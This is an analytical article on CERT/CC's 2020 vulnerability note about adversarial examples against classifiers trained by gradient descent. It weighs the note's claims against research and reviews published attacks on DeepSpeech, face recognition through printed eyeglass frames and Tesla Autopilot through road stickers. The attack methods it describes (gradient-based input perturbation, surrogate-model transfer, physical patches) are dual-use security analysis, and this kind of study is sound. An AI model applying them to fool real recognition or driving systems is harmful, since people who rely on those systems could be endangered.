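# CERT/CC's 2020 Vulnerability Note on Misclassification by Machine-Learning Classifiers (VU#425163)

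## What CERT/CC published in March 2020

CERT/CC, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, published a security notice titled "Machine learning classifiers trained via gradient descent are vulnerable to arbitrary misclassification attack" (Vulnerability Note VU#425163) on 19 March 2020. Allen Householder, Jonathan Spring, Nathan VanHoudnos and Oren Wright, all of the university's Software Engineering Institute (SEI), wrote it.

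The notice concerns gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, and so applies to a large part of modern machine learning. Notices of this kind usually concern a product, such as a particular version of a web server or a phone's operating system. No company owns gradient descent, and nobody can issue a patch for it.

Three of the note's four authors returned to the subject that October at the New Security Paradigms Workshop. In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) discussed the note at length as their worked example and asked what would happen to software security routines if machine-learning flaws received the same identifiers as software flaws.

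### CERT/CC and its vulnerability notes

CERT/CC is part of the SEI, a research centre funded by the US government. The Morris worm, a self-copying program that spread across the early internet in November 1988, led to its creation. Scherlis and Squires, who had both worked on the response, urged the head of DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, to set up a round-the-clock team. The Computer Emergency Response Team was established at the SEI on 14 November, according to a later report in Communications of the ACM. In its launch press release, CERT described its work as coordinating experts in the community, who would find the solutions.

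CERT/CC still does this work, which it calls coordinated vulnerability disclosure. It collects reports from people who find flaws, shares them with those who can act on them, and then publishes the flaws and their mitigations. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, a researcher normally sends in a report, and CERT/CC checks it, decides whether to take the case, and then contacts the vendor, meaning the company or project responsible for the software. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC discloses the flaw publicly 45 days later by default, whether or not a patch exists, and promises a good-faith effort to warn vendors beforehand.

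The public product of this process is the vulnerability note. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Notes Database* holds more than 3,500 notes covering over 2,300 vendors, and most came out of private coordination. CERT/CC defines a vulnerability broadly, as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate an explicit or implicit security policy. Programming mistakes, design decisions and changes in a system's environment can all create such conditions.

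A note from eight days earlier is a fair example of the usual format. In *Microsoft SMBv3 compression remote code execution vulnerability*, Dormann (2020) described a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files over a network, which let a stranger run programs on someone else's machine without logging in. The note lists one vendor, Microsoft, with the status "Affected". Under "Solution", Dormann told readers to install Microsoft's update and gave the exact command to switch off the faulty feature for those who could not. The flaw is rated 10 out of 10 for technical severity on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), and its identifier, CVE-2020-0796, appears near the foot of the page.

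CVE IDs and VU# numbers belong to different systems. CERT/CC uses VU# numbers to track its own cases. A CVE ID is an entry in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list, which the American non-profit MITRE runs for the whole industry, and it normally stands for one flaw in one product. MITRE lets other organisations assign CVE IDs, and about 120 did so in 2020. The CVE Program lists CERT/CC as one of them, for flaws connected with its coordination work. Some of CERT/CC's notes cover several CVE IDs, and a few, as Spring and colleagues point out, describe problems that fall outside the CVE scheme.

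In practice the CVE ID matters far more than the VU# number. Spring and colleagues explain that the US National Vulnerability Database includes only vulnerabilities with a CVE ID, and that commercial scanners work by matching product versions against CVE IDs. When federal rules require agencies to patch all known vulnerabilities, people generally take "known" to mean "in the National Vulnerability Database". VU#425163 has only a VU# number, so it isn't in the database, scanners don't look for it, and the patching rules, as generally understood, don't cover it.

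### Classifiers, gradient descent and adversarial examples

A classifier is a program that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. Given a photograph of a road sign, for example, it returns "stop" or "speed limit". In machine learning, an engineer picks a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a training procedure sets them using examples that people have already labelled, so nobody writes rules for telling the signs apart. Neural networks are one family of such functions. They pass the input through layers of simple arithmetic, and large ones have billions of parameters.

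Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. The note mentions cross-entropy loss, a common choice, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. If the classifier gives "stop" a probability of 90% for an image of a stop sign, the loss is about 0.1, and if it gives only 1%, the loss is about 4.6. The ideal parameters would minimize the average loss over every input the classifier might meet.

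For a neural network, finding that ideal usually takes more computation than is practical, so engineers use gradient descent to look for parameters that are good enough. The gradient lists, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. The training program moves the parameters a small step in the direction opposite the gradient, recalculates the gradient, and repeats, often many thousands of times. Each step replaces θ with θ − η∇L, where θ stands for the parameters, ∇L for the gradient of the loss and η for the size of the step. The note's formal statement uses stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient at each step from a small random batch of examples because going through all of them every time would be too slow.

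An attacker can use the same arithmetic on the picture. He keeps the parameters fixed, calculates how the loss changes with each pixel, and shifts the pixels slightly to raise the loss. After enough of these shifts, the classifier gets the picture wrong, though a person may see no difference. To get a particular wrong answer, the attacker lowers the loss for that answer instead. The altered input is called an adversarial example. *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks* (Han and Rubinstein, 2017), which prefers the term "adversarial samples", defines them as crafted inputs that resemble legitimate ones but cause misclassification. *Machine Learning 101*, a tutorial from the security consultancy NCC Group, gives the common example of stop sign images that are changed slightly so that they are classified as something else. Researchers commonly limit the attacker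 to a perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest change to the input they allow.

The difficulty of an attack depends on the attacker's access to the model. With full access, the attacker has a copy of the model and can calculate the gradient directly. With query access, the attacker can only submit inputs and look at the outputs, like anyone using a classifier over the internet. Much of the literature calls these white-box and black-box attacks. More access makes an attack easier, but Spring and colleagues describe query-access attacks as readily feasible. They cite a special case in which an attacker gained full access by rebuilding the model almost exactly from its outputs for well-chosen queries.

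### The note, field by field

In a two-sentence overview, CERT/CC states that an attacker who can influence the items a classifier receives can force it to make arbitrary mistakes, and that the damage depends on the classifier's purpose.

The description places the flaw "in the algorithm" rather than in anyone's code. It states in plain language that an adversary who can interact with the standard use of this type of algorithm can always fool it, and that the attacks known to CERT/CC took anywhere from seconds to weeks on ordinary computers. It then gives a formal version in terms of an input x, an altered input x′ and a budget ε. One sentence loosely attributes the vulnerability to using gradient descent "to determine classification of inputs", when gradient descent sets the parameters beforehand and the fitted network does the classifying. The formal version describes this correctly.

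Under "Impact" the authors give three illustrations, from speech recognition, face recognition and Tesla's Autopilot, and warn that the list is not exhaustive.

CERT/CC begins the "Solution" field by admitting that it is "currently unaware of a specific practical solution". Instead of linking to an update, as Dormann could, VU#425163 recommends general defences. These are adversarial training (including adversarial examples in the training data), testing against known attacks, and the ordinary security practice of surrounding a tool with other protections. It also advises against cleaning up the input before classification or obscuring the gradient, because both fail against an attacker who knows about them.

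CERT/CC uses the acknowledgements in a Vulnerability Note to credit whoever discovered and reported the flaw, according to its *Field Descriptions*, but VU#425163 credits no discoverer. Its acknowledgements instead refer readers to two surveys of the research literature for a brief history. One is a 2016 survey by Papernot and colleagues, and the other is Biggio and Roli's *Wild Patterns: Ten Years After the Rise of Adversarial Machine Learning*.

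Vulnerability notes normally list vendors and mark each one Affected, Not Affected or Unknown. In this note, CERT/CC instead wrote one sentence explaining that it had notified no vendors because the advisory is generic.

The base score of 0 in the CVSS table is much more likely to come from an empty form than from a finding that the flaw is harmless. The vector beside it, where an analyst records the judgements that produce a score, contains only dashes. The listing in CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Notes Database* shows the 0 without the vector, one line below the 7.8 for the Microsoft flaw. (The Microsoft flaw has a base score of 10, but the listing shows the score after adjustments for factors such as the existence of an official fix.) Other notes also have a 0, including one on Bluetooth pairing from May 2020 and one on a compiler's stack protection from 2019. CERT/CC stopped providing CVSS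 scores in May 2020, two months after the machine-learning note came out.

The eleven references are mostly research papers and free software for testing models against attacks. A Tencent laboratory's report on Tesla's Autopilot comes closest to an ordinary account of a product flaw.

The note's "Date Public" is 19 March 2020. CERT/CC defines that field as the day the public first knew of the vulnerability, so the date is years too late. The surveys in the acknowledgements show this, as the earliest attack on a machine-learning algorithm that Biggio and Roli document dates from 2004. CERT/CC fills the field with the publication date by default, which is probably what happened here.

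CERT/CC last updated the note on 4 June 2020, when it reached revision 25 after eleven weeks. That number of revisions is not evidence of a struggle over the wording, since Dormann's Microsoft note reached revision 28 in about the same time and was also last revised on 4 June, roughly two hours later. CERT/CC does not seem to have changed the text since, as its listing still gives 4 June 2020 as the date of the last update. The advice on the page, including the phrase "currently unaware", is therefore more than six years old.

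### What the note covers

VU#425163 defines its scope using a taxonomy that Kumar and colleagues, a group centred on Microsoft and Harvard, wrote to give engineers, lawyers and policy makers a shared vocabulary. The taxonomy lists eleven kinds of deliberate attack on machine-learning systems, and the note covers two of them: perturbation attacks, in which the attacker alters the input itself, and adversarial examples in the physical domain, such as a sticker on a road.

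The other nine are outside the note's scope, and someone who followed all its recommendations could still be vulnerable to any of them. The best known is poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data so that the model learns the wrong thing. Several others are kinds of theft. An attacker may copy a model by querying it, work out whether a given person's record was in the training data, or reconstruct parts of that data, and a dishonest provider of machine-learning services may recover a customer's data directly. The rest are backdoors, attacks on the supply chain through which people download models, attacks that make a system do a task its owner never intended, and exploitation of bugs in the underlying software.

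The note is less clear about which models it covers. The title refers to classifiers trained by gradient descent and the overview to machine-learning models trained that way, but the formal statement is restricted to neural networks. The note mentions other machine-learning systems, which gradient descent does not train, but does not cover them. That does not mean those systems are safe. Han and Rubinstein, summing up earlier experiments, list decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers among the models that adversarial samples easily fool, and neither is usually built with gradient descent. A company that replaced its neural network with a decision tree would fall outside the terms of VU#425163, but its system might be no harder to attack.

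## Does training by gradient descent make a classifier vulnerable?

In the title of VU#425163, CERT/CC attributes the vulnerability to training by gradient descent. That claim needs checking if a decision tree trained without gradient descent is about as easy to fool. The check should start with the note's formal statement, which is exact enough to be right or wrong.

### The formal statement

The statement begins with an input x and its correct label y. For a picture, x is just the list of pixel values. A function f takes the input and the parameters θ and produces the classifier's answer, and L is the loss. Training aims for the parameters with the lowest expected loss:

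θ* = min_θ E[ L(f(θ, x), y) ]

E is the average over all the inputs and labels the classifier might encounter. Strictly, the formula should use "arg min", because "min" gives the lowest loss rather than the parameters that achieve it. Stochastic gradient descent finds θ̂, the "good enough" substitute for θ*. The fitted neural network is f(θ̂, ·), where the dot marks where an input goes.

CERT/CC states that for any network trained by gradient descent, it is possible to find an x′ that differs from x by less than "some arbitrary" ε but has "an arbitrarily different label" y′ instead of x's label y.

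In these symbols, training changes θ, while an attack keeps θ̂ fixed and changes x. Han and Rubinstein write the attack as x_{t+1} = x_t − ε_t ∇ₓf(x_t), where f is the score for the correct class, ∇ₓ is the gradient with respect to the input, and ε_t is the size of step t (a different quantity from the note's ε). The attacker repeats this step until the score crosses the threshold and the label changes. This attack is usually called "the gradient descent method", and Han and Rubinstein include a footnote distinguishing it from the optimisation method of the same name.

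CERT/CC's phrase about using gradient descent "to determine classification" blurs the same two things. Deleting the training code after the network is trained would not make an attack any harder.

The formula also doesn't include x′. Expected loss is an average over the inputs that normally occur, with no special weight on the points right next to them. A network could have an excellent average loss and still have a misclassified point very close to each photograph in the test set, provided that such points almost never come up by chance. That could be as true of the ideal θ* as of the approximate θ̂. The note implies that the approximation introduces the flaw, but it gives no reason to think the ideal parameters would be safe.

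### A linear example

A very simple classifier shows where the vulnerability comes from. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and answers "cat" if the total is positive and "dog" if it is negative. Suppose it has 3,072 inputs, the number of values in a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, each between 0 and 1. The weights have an average absolute value of 0.01, and a certain picture of a cat has a score of 0.8.

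The attacker lowers every input that has a positive weight and raises every input that has a negative one, all by the same amount ε. Each change pulls the score down by ε times the size of that weight, so the total drop is

ε × 3,072 × 0.01 = 30.72 ε

Digital pictures normally store brightness in steps of 1/255. If the attacker changes every input by 8 steps, the score falls by about 0.96, from 0.8 to −0.16, and the cat becomes a dog. If he changes every input by a single step, the score falls by only 0.12 and the cat stays a cat. The break-even point is 0.8/30.72, or about 6.6/255. Below that, nobody can flip this label, however clever the attack, because every input is already moving in the worst possible direction. (Some pixels may already be fully black or white and unable to move further, which only helps the defender.)

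Random noise does far less damage. If each input independently moved up or down by 8/255 with equal chance, the changes would mostly cancel, and with equal-sized weights the score would typically shift by about 0.02. A classifier can therefore handle grainy photographs well and still fail badly against someone who knows its weights.

The arithmetic in this example would be the same whether the weights came from gradient descent, an exact statistical formula or somebody typing them in by hand.

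### Which ε, and how often is "always"?

"Some arbitrary ε" has two natural readings, and neither gives a useful claim.

If the claim means every ε, however small, it is false. The cat picture above, for example, is safe at 1/255. The claim is also false for neural networks in general, because the scores of the usual kinds vary continuously. If "cat" scores strictly highest at x, it also scores highest throughout some neighbourhood of x, though perhaps a tiny one. Ordinary image files store pixel values in steps of 1/255, so if every change must be smaller than that, x′ must equal x.

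If the claim means only that an attack succeeds at some ε, it is true but trivial, because an ε of 1 lets the attacker replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog.

The note presumably means something in between, a change too small for a person to notice or care about. On that reading the evidence is strong. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports on an ordinary network that correctly labels 94.78% of the test pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Its robust accuracy, the share of pictures it still labels correctly when an attacker may change each input by up to 8/255, is 0%. That budget is the most common choice for CIFAR-10, and within it "always" is literally true of this network on the test set.

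Training by gradient descent does not make every network vulnerable. Adversarial training raises robust accuracy above zero, and certified defences can prove that no attack within a certain radius will work, though *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes such guarantees as often overly conservative. One successful attack proves that a label is fragile, but a failed attack proves very little, since a better one may succeed. Salvatore and colleagues therefore treat robust accuracy measured by running attacks as an upper limit on the true figure.

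The note also doesn't specify how to measure the "difference" between x and x′. The 8/255 budget limits the largest change to any single input. Han and Rubinstein instead add up the sizes of all the changes, and most of the theory below uses Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The same attack looks quite different under different measures. Moving every input by 6.6/255 seems tiny, but it is a Euclidean distance of about 1.4, where two random points in the space of such pictures are about 23 apart.

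The remaining phrase, "arbitrarily different label", must mean that the attacker picks the label, because a label can't be more or less different. With two classes, there is only one wrong label to pick. With ten, forcing a particular label is a stronger requirement than forcing any wrong one, but Salvatore and colleagues describe standard networks as having every image close to every other class.

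### Fragile classifiers that gradient descent did not train

Gradient descent doesn't seem to be the cause of the vulnerability. The linear example suggests that classifiers built in other ways are no more robust, and there is similar evidence for other kinds of model.

Avoiding gradient descent doesn't make a classifier immune. Han and Rubinstein's list of easily fooled models includes decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, so it has no useful gradient for an attacker to follow. The attacker can instead train a stand-in model that does have a gradient, attack that, and try the resulting inputs on the real target. Han and Rubinstein describe work in which Papernot and colleagues did this, and in one case more than 80% of the inputs fooled the target. They also describe a follow-up on how well such inputs carry over among neural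 networks, logistic regression, support vector machines, decision trees and nearest neighbours. Their summary is second-hand and gives no attack budgets, so it doesn't show whether a tree is more or less fragile than a network.

Han and Rubinstein tested attacks on support vector machines, which draw a boundary between classes by solving an optimisation problem that software can solve more or less exactly. Training therefore doesn't settle for a "good enough" θ̂, yet the attacks still worked on handwritten digits and spam. They succeeded much less often when the kernel width was set so that each training example influenced only its near neighbours, but some of that drop came from a weakness in the attack. In a toy case with two features, the score became so flat in places that the attack's steps went in the wrong direction, though the boundary could still be crossed. Han and Rubinstein then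 built a different attack that did better when there were more than two classes.

A network can be vulnerable even before it is trained. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) summarises a series of proofs that small adversarial changes exist for several families of neural networks with random weights, which is how networks start out before gradient descent. Vardi and colleagues point out that trained networks aren't random, so the proofs don't explain why the vulnerability survives training.

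So gradient descent is not necessary for the flaw. A weaker version of CERT/CC's claim could still be right if robust networks exist and gradient descent keeps failing to find them.

### Does gradient descent miss the robust networks?

Training by gradient descent provably makes classifiers vulnerable on some artificial problems. Vardi and colleagues studied small networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, trained by gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. A ReLU neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise.

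They illustrate the idea with a dataset in which each example has a single non-zero input, a different one each time, with value √d, where d is the number of inputs. Half of the examples belong to the positive class and half to the negative class. Two networks classify all of them correctly, each with one neuron per example:

- In the first network, a neuron switches on only when its input is more than halfway to its training value. An attacker must move an example a distance of at least √d/2 before any other neuron reacts. With 3,072 inputs, that is about 28.
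- In the second network, the weights are half as large and there is no threshold, so a neuron reacts to the slightest positive input. The attacker takes a positive example and adds 4/√d to every input belonging to the negative class. Each of those d/2 neurons responds with only 4/d, but together they contribute 2, and the score goes from 1 to −1. The distance moved is about 2.8, whatever the size of d.

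This is the linear example over again, with many tiny pushes adding up to a large one.

Earlier mathematical work had shown that gradient flow, once it classifies every training example correctly, heads towards solutions whose parameters are small relative to the scores they produce. Researchers call this kind of tendency an implicit bias and often credit it with helping networks do well on new data. Here it favours the second network, which has smaller weights. Vardi and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, every solution of this kind is fragile. One small change, added to some training examples and subtracted from others, changes the predicted class of all of them. The change depends only on the training data, so it works on any such network that gradient flow might reach.

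The theorem's assumptions are fairly restrictive. The training examples have to be nearly at right angles to each other, and there can be at most about a third as many of them as there are inputs, or fewer if the angles are less exact. An extension allows larger datasets, as long as the examples closest to the boundary meet these conditions. The result applies only to training examples, not new ones. The experiments went beyond the theorem, using up to d^1.5 examples, where d is the number of inputs, and hidden layers of 100 to 8,000 neurons. The same change still flipped the classification of nearly all the examples. However, the labels were random, so the networks could only memorise them.

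Later papers studied data that falls into clusters. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei and colleagues, 2023) proved that, on such data, the solutions favoured by the implicit bias do well on new examples but remain fragile. *Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) worked out what ordinary gradient descent does on this kind of data after a finite number of steps. If a class called "vehicle" contains cars, ships and aeroplanes, a robust network would have separate neurons for each. In the paper's setting, gradient descent instead makes every "vehicle" neuron respond to the average of all the groups, which is enough to label ordinary inputs almost perfectly. With k groups in total, the input change needed to fool the resulting network is roughly √k times smaller than the change needed to fool a robust one, or about a third of the size for ten groups.

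The theorem requires the number of inputs to grow at least as fast as k^10, where k is the number of groups. Taken at face value, ten groups would require about ten billion inputs, more than any photograph has. But the averaging also appeared in an experiment with ten groups and 3,072 inputs, so the condition probably has more to do with the difficulty of the proof than with when the averaging occurs.

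A result in the same paper counts against CERT/CC's wording. When Li and colleagues gave the training program finer labels, one for each group instead of one for each class, gradient descent found a robust network. Li and colleagues also constructed a fragile network that fits the finer labels perfectly, so the labels alone don't guarantee robustness, but gradient descent didn't find that network. They saw a similar effect on real pictures when they merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two. A network trained on all ten labels, and then used only to tell the two merged classes apart, resisted attacks better than one trained on the two labels alone.

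Changing the network can have the same effect as changing the labels. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, used clustered data in which any two cluster centres are √2 apart. No classifier can withstand an attack of half that distance, about 0.71, because the attacker can then reach the midpoint between the classes. An ordinary ReLU network with 20 clusters fails at about 0.22. Min and Vidal replaced the ReLU with a version that responds much more weakly to inputs pointing in a different direction from the neuron's weights, and conjectured that plain training would then find a robust network. In *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*, Min and Vidal (2025) proved that gradient flow gets arbitrarily close to the 0.71 limit as the clusters become tighter, with no adversarial examples in training. The proof assumes very small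 starting weights, equal numbers of examples per cluster and a squared-error loss. In their experiment, using a deeper ReLU network, another common type of neuron or a linear classifier didn't help.

This is a direct counterexample to the note's formal statement, which covers neural networks "broadly defined". A neural network trained in the standard way was nearly as robust as any classifier could be on that data.

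Even if gradient descent would eventually reach a robust boundary, it may get there too slowly to help. In *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026) analysed a network with two neurons and two training examples, one at −1 and one at 1. The most robust boundary is at 0, halfway between them. Gradient descent does converge to it, but the remaining error shrinks only like 1/ln t, where t is the number of steps. Halving the error therefore requires squaring the number of steps. Halving the error left after a thousand steps takes about a million steps, and halving it again takes about a trillion. Smorodinsky and colleagues think larger networks are highly unlikely to converge faster, which is plausible but is an extrapolation from two neurons.

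Whether gradient descent makes a classifier vulnerable also depends on the loss. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) covers linear classifiers trained on an adversarial loss, which scores each example at its worst point within the perturbation budget. In that setting, gradient descent, the optimiser CERT/CC warned about, tends towards the boundary with the widest robust margin.

All of these theorems concern models with at most one hidden layer, mostly trained on tidy artificial data, so nobody has proved that gradient descent is why a large image classifier is fragile. They do support the claim that gradient descent misses existing robust solutions for some combinations of data, labels, network and loss, and finds them for others. CERT/CC couldn't have cited any of this in March 2020, as the result by Vardi and colleagues came out almost two years later.

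### Other explanations

Most of the competing explanations for adversarial examples don't involve the training algorithm at all.

One is the number of inputs. In the linear example, 3,072 changes too small to see add up to a large one, which would be harder with only 57 inputs, the number in Han and Rubinstein's spam data. Salvatore and colleagues make a more elaborate version of this argument. For each class, they repeatedly adjusted random noise to produce images that a network assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence, then measured how many independent directions these images spread out in. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, it was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, while the real photographs in a class spread out in only 10 to 20. They argue that each class fills nearly all of the space of possible images, so every picture is close to every class. Across 18 networks, those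 whose classes spread out in fewer directions were more robust.

The comparison isn't quite like for like, because it sets the photographs that people happen to take against everything a search can find in a network. People would also recognise a cat photograph with a little noise added in any direction, so the set of images that a person would call a cat has far more than 20 dimensions. In the simplified model, filling all the dimensions reduces the squared distance from a random point to a class from about 500 to about 50. That leaves a distance of about 7, while changing all 3,072 inputs by 8/255 covers only about 1.7. High dimension surely helps the attacker, but in this model it doesn't bring the class within range of such a change, and the pattern across the 18 networks is only a correlation.

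Another explanation attributes the vulnerability to the data. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) summarises the influential 2019 account by Ilyas and colleagues, in which networks rely on patterns that predict the label on ordinary pictures but don't survive small changes. If a faint texture goes with cats in nearly every photograph, a classifier trained only for accuracy should use it, and any good training method, not just gradient descent, would find it. This also fits the gap in the note's formula, since expected loss rewards a fragile pattern just as much as a sturdy one.

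A newer proposed cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than its internal representation has dimensions, so the features interfere with each other. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that this may be a major cause of adversarial examples, or even the main one. In toy models, they found that changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and that changing robustness changed superposition. In a full-sized image network, they showed only that training for robustness affects superposition. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) makes the more modest claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

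These explanations can all be partly right. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* combines two of them, with evidence that adversarial training makes a network drop the fragile patterns, which leaves it fewer features to pack in. Gorton and Lewis write that there is still "no consensus" on the fundamental mechanism, which is a good reason for a security notice not to name one.

Min and Vidal cite proofs that no robust classifier exists for certain kinds of data. In those cases, no change of training method would help.

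### What the note could have claimed

The note would have been more exact if it had not given gradient descent as the cause and had specified how large a change the attacker may make to the input. It might have read: "Classifiers trained only for accuracy on ordinary inputs, including most neural networks, are usually vulnerable to small deliberate changes in their input. For many inputs, an attacker can find a change that people would not notice but that makes the classifier give a wrong answer, often one the attacker chose. Other kinds of classifier can have the same flaw."

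The formal version of the claim drops "always" and "arbitrary" and fixes a distance measure and a value of ε in advance. The claim is then that for a large share of inputs x with correct label y, the fitted classifier gives some x′ within ε of x a label other than y. Anyone can test this on a particular model by measuring that share, which is 100% for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network above at ε = 8/255.

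Somebody then has to choose ε, and no single value would suit every system the note covers. A budget of 8/255 is a reasonable guess at how much change people overlook in a small photograph, but it means little for a spam filter, because the sender can rewrite the whole email as long as it still sells the product.

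## The note's examples of harm and the missing severity score

The note's three examples of harm, from speech recognition, face recognition and driver assistance, all come from published experiments. Most of the attacks worked, but the note omits several of the conditions under which they worked.

### Speech recognition

According to CERT/CC, an attacker who can pick the audio clip can make speech recognition software transcribe any text. *Audio Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2018) showed this for Mozilla's version of the DeepSpeech neural network.

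DeepSpeech divides a clip into 50 frames per second and calculates the probability of every letter, a space and a blank for each frame. Carlini and Wagner changed the sound samples step by step to lower the loss for their chosen phrase, with a limit on how loud the change could be. Each time DeepSpeech transcribed the phrase, they lowered the limit, until the attack stopped working.

Carlini and Wagner took 100 recordings, picked ten wrong phrases at random for each, and got the network to transcribe the wrong phrase exactly in all 1,000 cases. The phrases had to fit the length of the clip, because the network can produce at most 50 characters per second. On average the change was 31 decibels quieter than the recording, which they compare to the difference between a quiet room and a person talking. That makes the peak of the change about 1/35 of the peak of the recording. The 95% interval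 was wide, though, from 15 to 45 decibels. At 15 decibels the ratio is about 1/6, and a listener would probably hear the change.

The same method made DeepSpeech transcribe five-second clips of classical music as sentences, though this took a somewhat louder change to the audio. It could also make the network transcribe nothing when someone was speaking. This was the easiest attack and took a change more than 45 decibels quieter than the speech.

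All of these attacks needed full access to the model and had to feed it the altered file directly. The attack failed when Carlini and Wagner played the clips through a loudspeaker and recorded them again, so they called it "a limited real-world threat". Faint random noise also broke the quietest versions. They could make an example withstand such noise by making the change about 10 decibels louder, and withstand MP3 compression by making it about 15 decibels louder. They expected later researchers to solve the loudspeaker problem, partly because attacks that synthesise commands from scratch already worked through loudspeakers.

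The note's wording, "if they can pick the audio clip", is therefore fair, but an attacker who can pick the clip could just record someone saying the phrase. Spring and colleagues make the same point about research on small changes in general. An attacker with permission to alter a file can usually alter all of it, so they find it somewhat implausible that he would stop at a small change. A subtle change is useful only when a person also listens to the clip. For example, someone uploading a recording of banned speech could keep the words out of an automatic filter's transcript while human listeners heard them normally.

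### Face recognition

The face recognition example began with Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016), who printed patterned eyeglass frames that let the wearer avoid recognition or pass for someone else. A printed object is harder to make than an altered file, because the attacker controls only a small part of the picture and no two images of the face are exactly alike. According to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* and a second survey, the researchers dealt with this by allowing changes only inside the outline of the frames, searching for one pattern that worked across a set of photographs, and penalising colours that a printer can't reproduce well.

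The second survey, *Adversarial Examples* (2017), reports a success rate of over 80% for avoiding recognition and a high success rate for impersonation that depended on the target. CERT/CC's statement that the attacker "can choose an arbitrary target identity" is too strong if some targets are harder to impersonate than others. A classifier of this kind can also only return people it already knows, so the attacker can choose only among them.

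Sharif and colleagues concentrated on systems to which the attacker has full access, but they also demonstrated similar techniques for attackers who can only query the system. According to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), one of the networks they targeted was the best of its time on a standard collection of face photographs.

*Invisible Mask* (2018), which proposes a rival attack using infrared light, criticises the frames as conspicuous and points out that the attacker needs a new pair for each target. This criticism helps the case for its own attack, but it seems reasonable for the first version of the frames. The note cites a later version. In *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (2018), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues designed these frames to be more robust and less conspicuous. They trained one network to draw frames and a second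 to tell them from real eyeglasses, so that the first learned to draw frames that looked ordinary. The resulting patterns also no longer depended on the attacker's own face.

### Tesla's Autopilot

Keen Security Lab, a research group at the Chinese company Tencent, tested a Tesla Model S in 2019. Its report, *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot*, describes two attempts to confuse the system that finds lane markings.

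The lab first tried to make a real lane line disappear. Patches around the line removed it from the car's display, but even the smallest patches that worked were obvious enough for a driver to notice. The lab concluded that it would be difficult to disable lane recognition in a moving Tesla with unobtrusive marks.

Creating a false lane was easier. The lab put a few small stickers on the road at an intersection. A car using Autosteer, which keeps a car in its lane, detected them as a continuation of the line on its right and drove into the oncoming lane.

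CERT/CC describes this as forcing the car to "change lanes arbitrarily". The lab showed one kind of wrong turn at one prepared intersection and gave no success rate. CERT/CC does mention that the demonstration took place on a closed course.

Whether the stickers exploited the flaw described in VU#425163 is also debatable. The lab suspected that Tesla had trained the network on many broken and partly covered lines, which would explain why it was so hard to hide lane lines from it. Jing, Tang and colleagues (2021), some of them from the same lab, attacked the same car in *Too Good to Be Safe* and blamed the lane detector's sensitivity. If a network has to find a lane in a few flecks of worn paint, it will also find one in a few stickers. Tencent's researchers put part of the blame on the rest of the car, which steered by the camera's lane lines alone. They argued that a car that could detect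 where the false lane led should have ignored it.

Tesla said the scenario was not "realistic" and that it expected the driver to take over if the car failed to recognise lanes, according to InsideEVs' *Hackers Cause Tesla Model S To Steer Itself Into Oncoming Lane*. Experts in FreightWaves' *Researchers trick Tesla Autopilot using stickers on the road* placed it outside the accepted scope of attacks on autonomous vehicles but agreed that it raised safety concerns. Relying on the driver is a weak defence because a driver who trusts Autosteer may have only a moment to react at an intersection.

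In the second Tesla example, from early 2020, Ben Nassi and his colleagues at Ben-Gurion University in Israel projected images onto the road and upright surfaces, in some cases from a drone. Spencer (2020) reports in *'Phantom’ menace endangers AV passengers, says study* that such an image could make a car brake suddenly because the driver assistance system treated it as a real object. Nassi told Spencer, "This is not a bug." Jing and colleagues, who were presenting their own attack, objected that the projections work only in the dark and that the driver can easily notice them.

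The note calls these "similar attacks", but they don't fit its formal statement well, because a bright picture on the road is a large change that anyone can see. The system may have recognised the object in the picture correctly and failed only to notice that it was flat. Comparing the camera's view with a depth sensor's readings might help with that, but it isn't obvious that a different training method would.

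### Seconds to weeks of computing

The speech attack is well within the note's range of seconds to weeks. Carlini and Wagner took about an hour to build one example on a single consumer graphics card, and they could build ten at once, which cut the time to a few minutes each.

The Tesla research shows why computing time is a poor measure of the effort needed to attack a commercial product. Besides the lane markings, Tencent's researchers attacked the automatic windscreen wipers, which a neural network switches on when its estimate of the chance of rain passes a threshold. They had to treat the network as a black box, so they couldn't calculate a gradient. Each attempt on the car took at least a second, so they also ruled out several published query-access attacks, which need a great many attempts.

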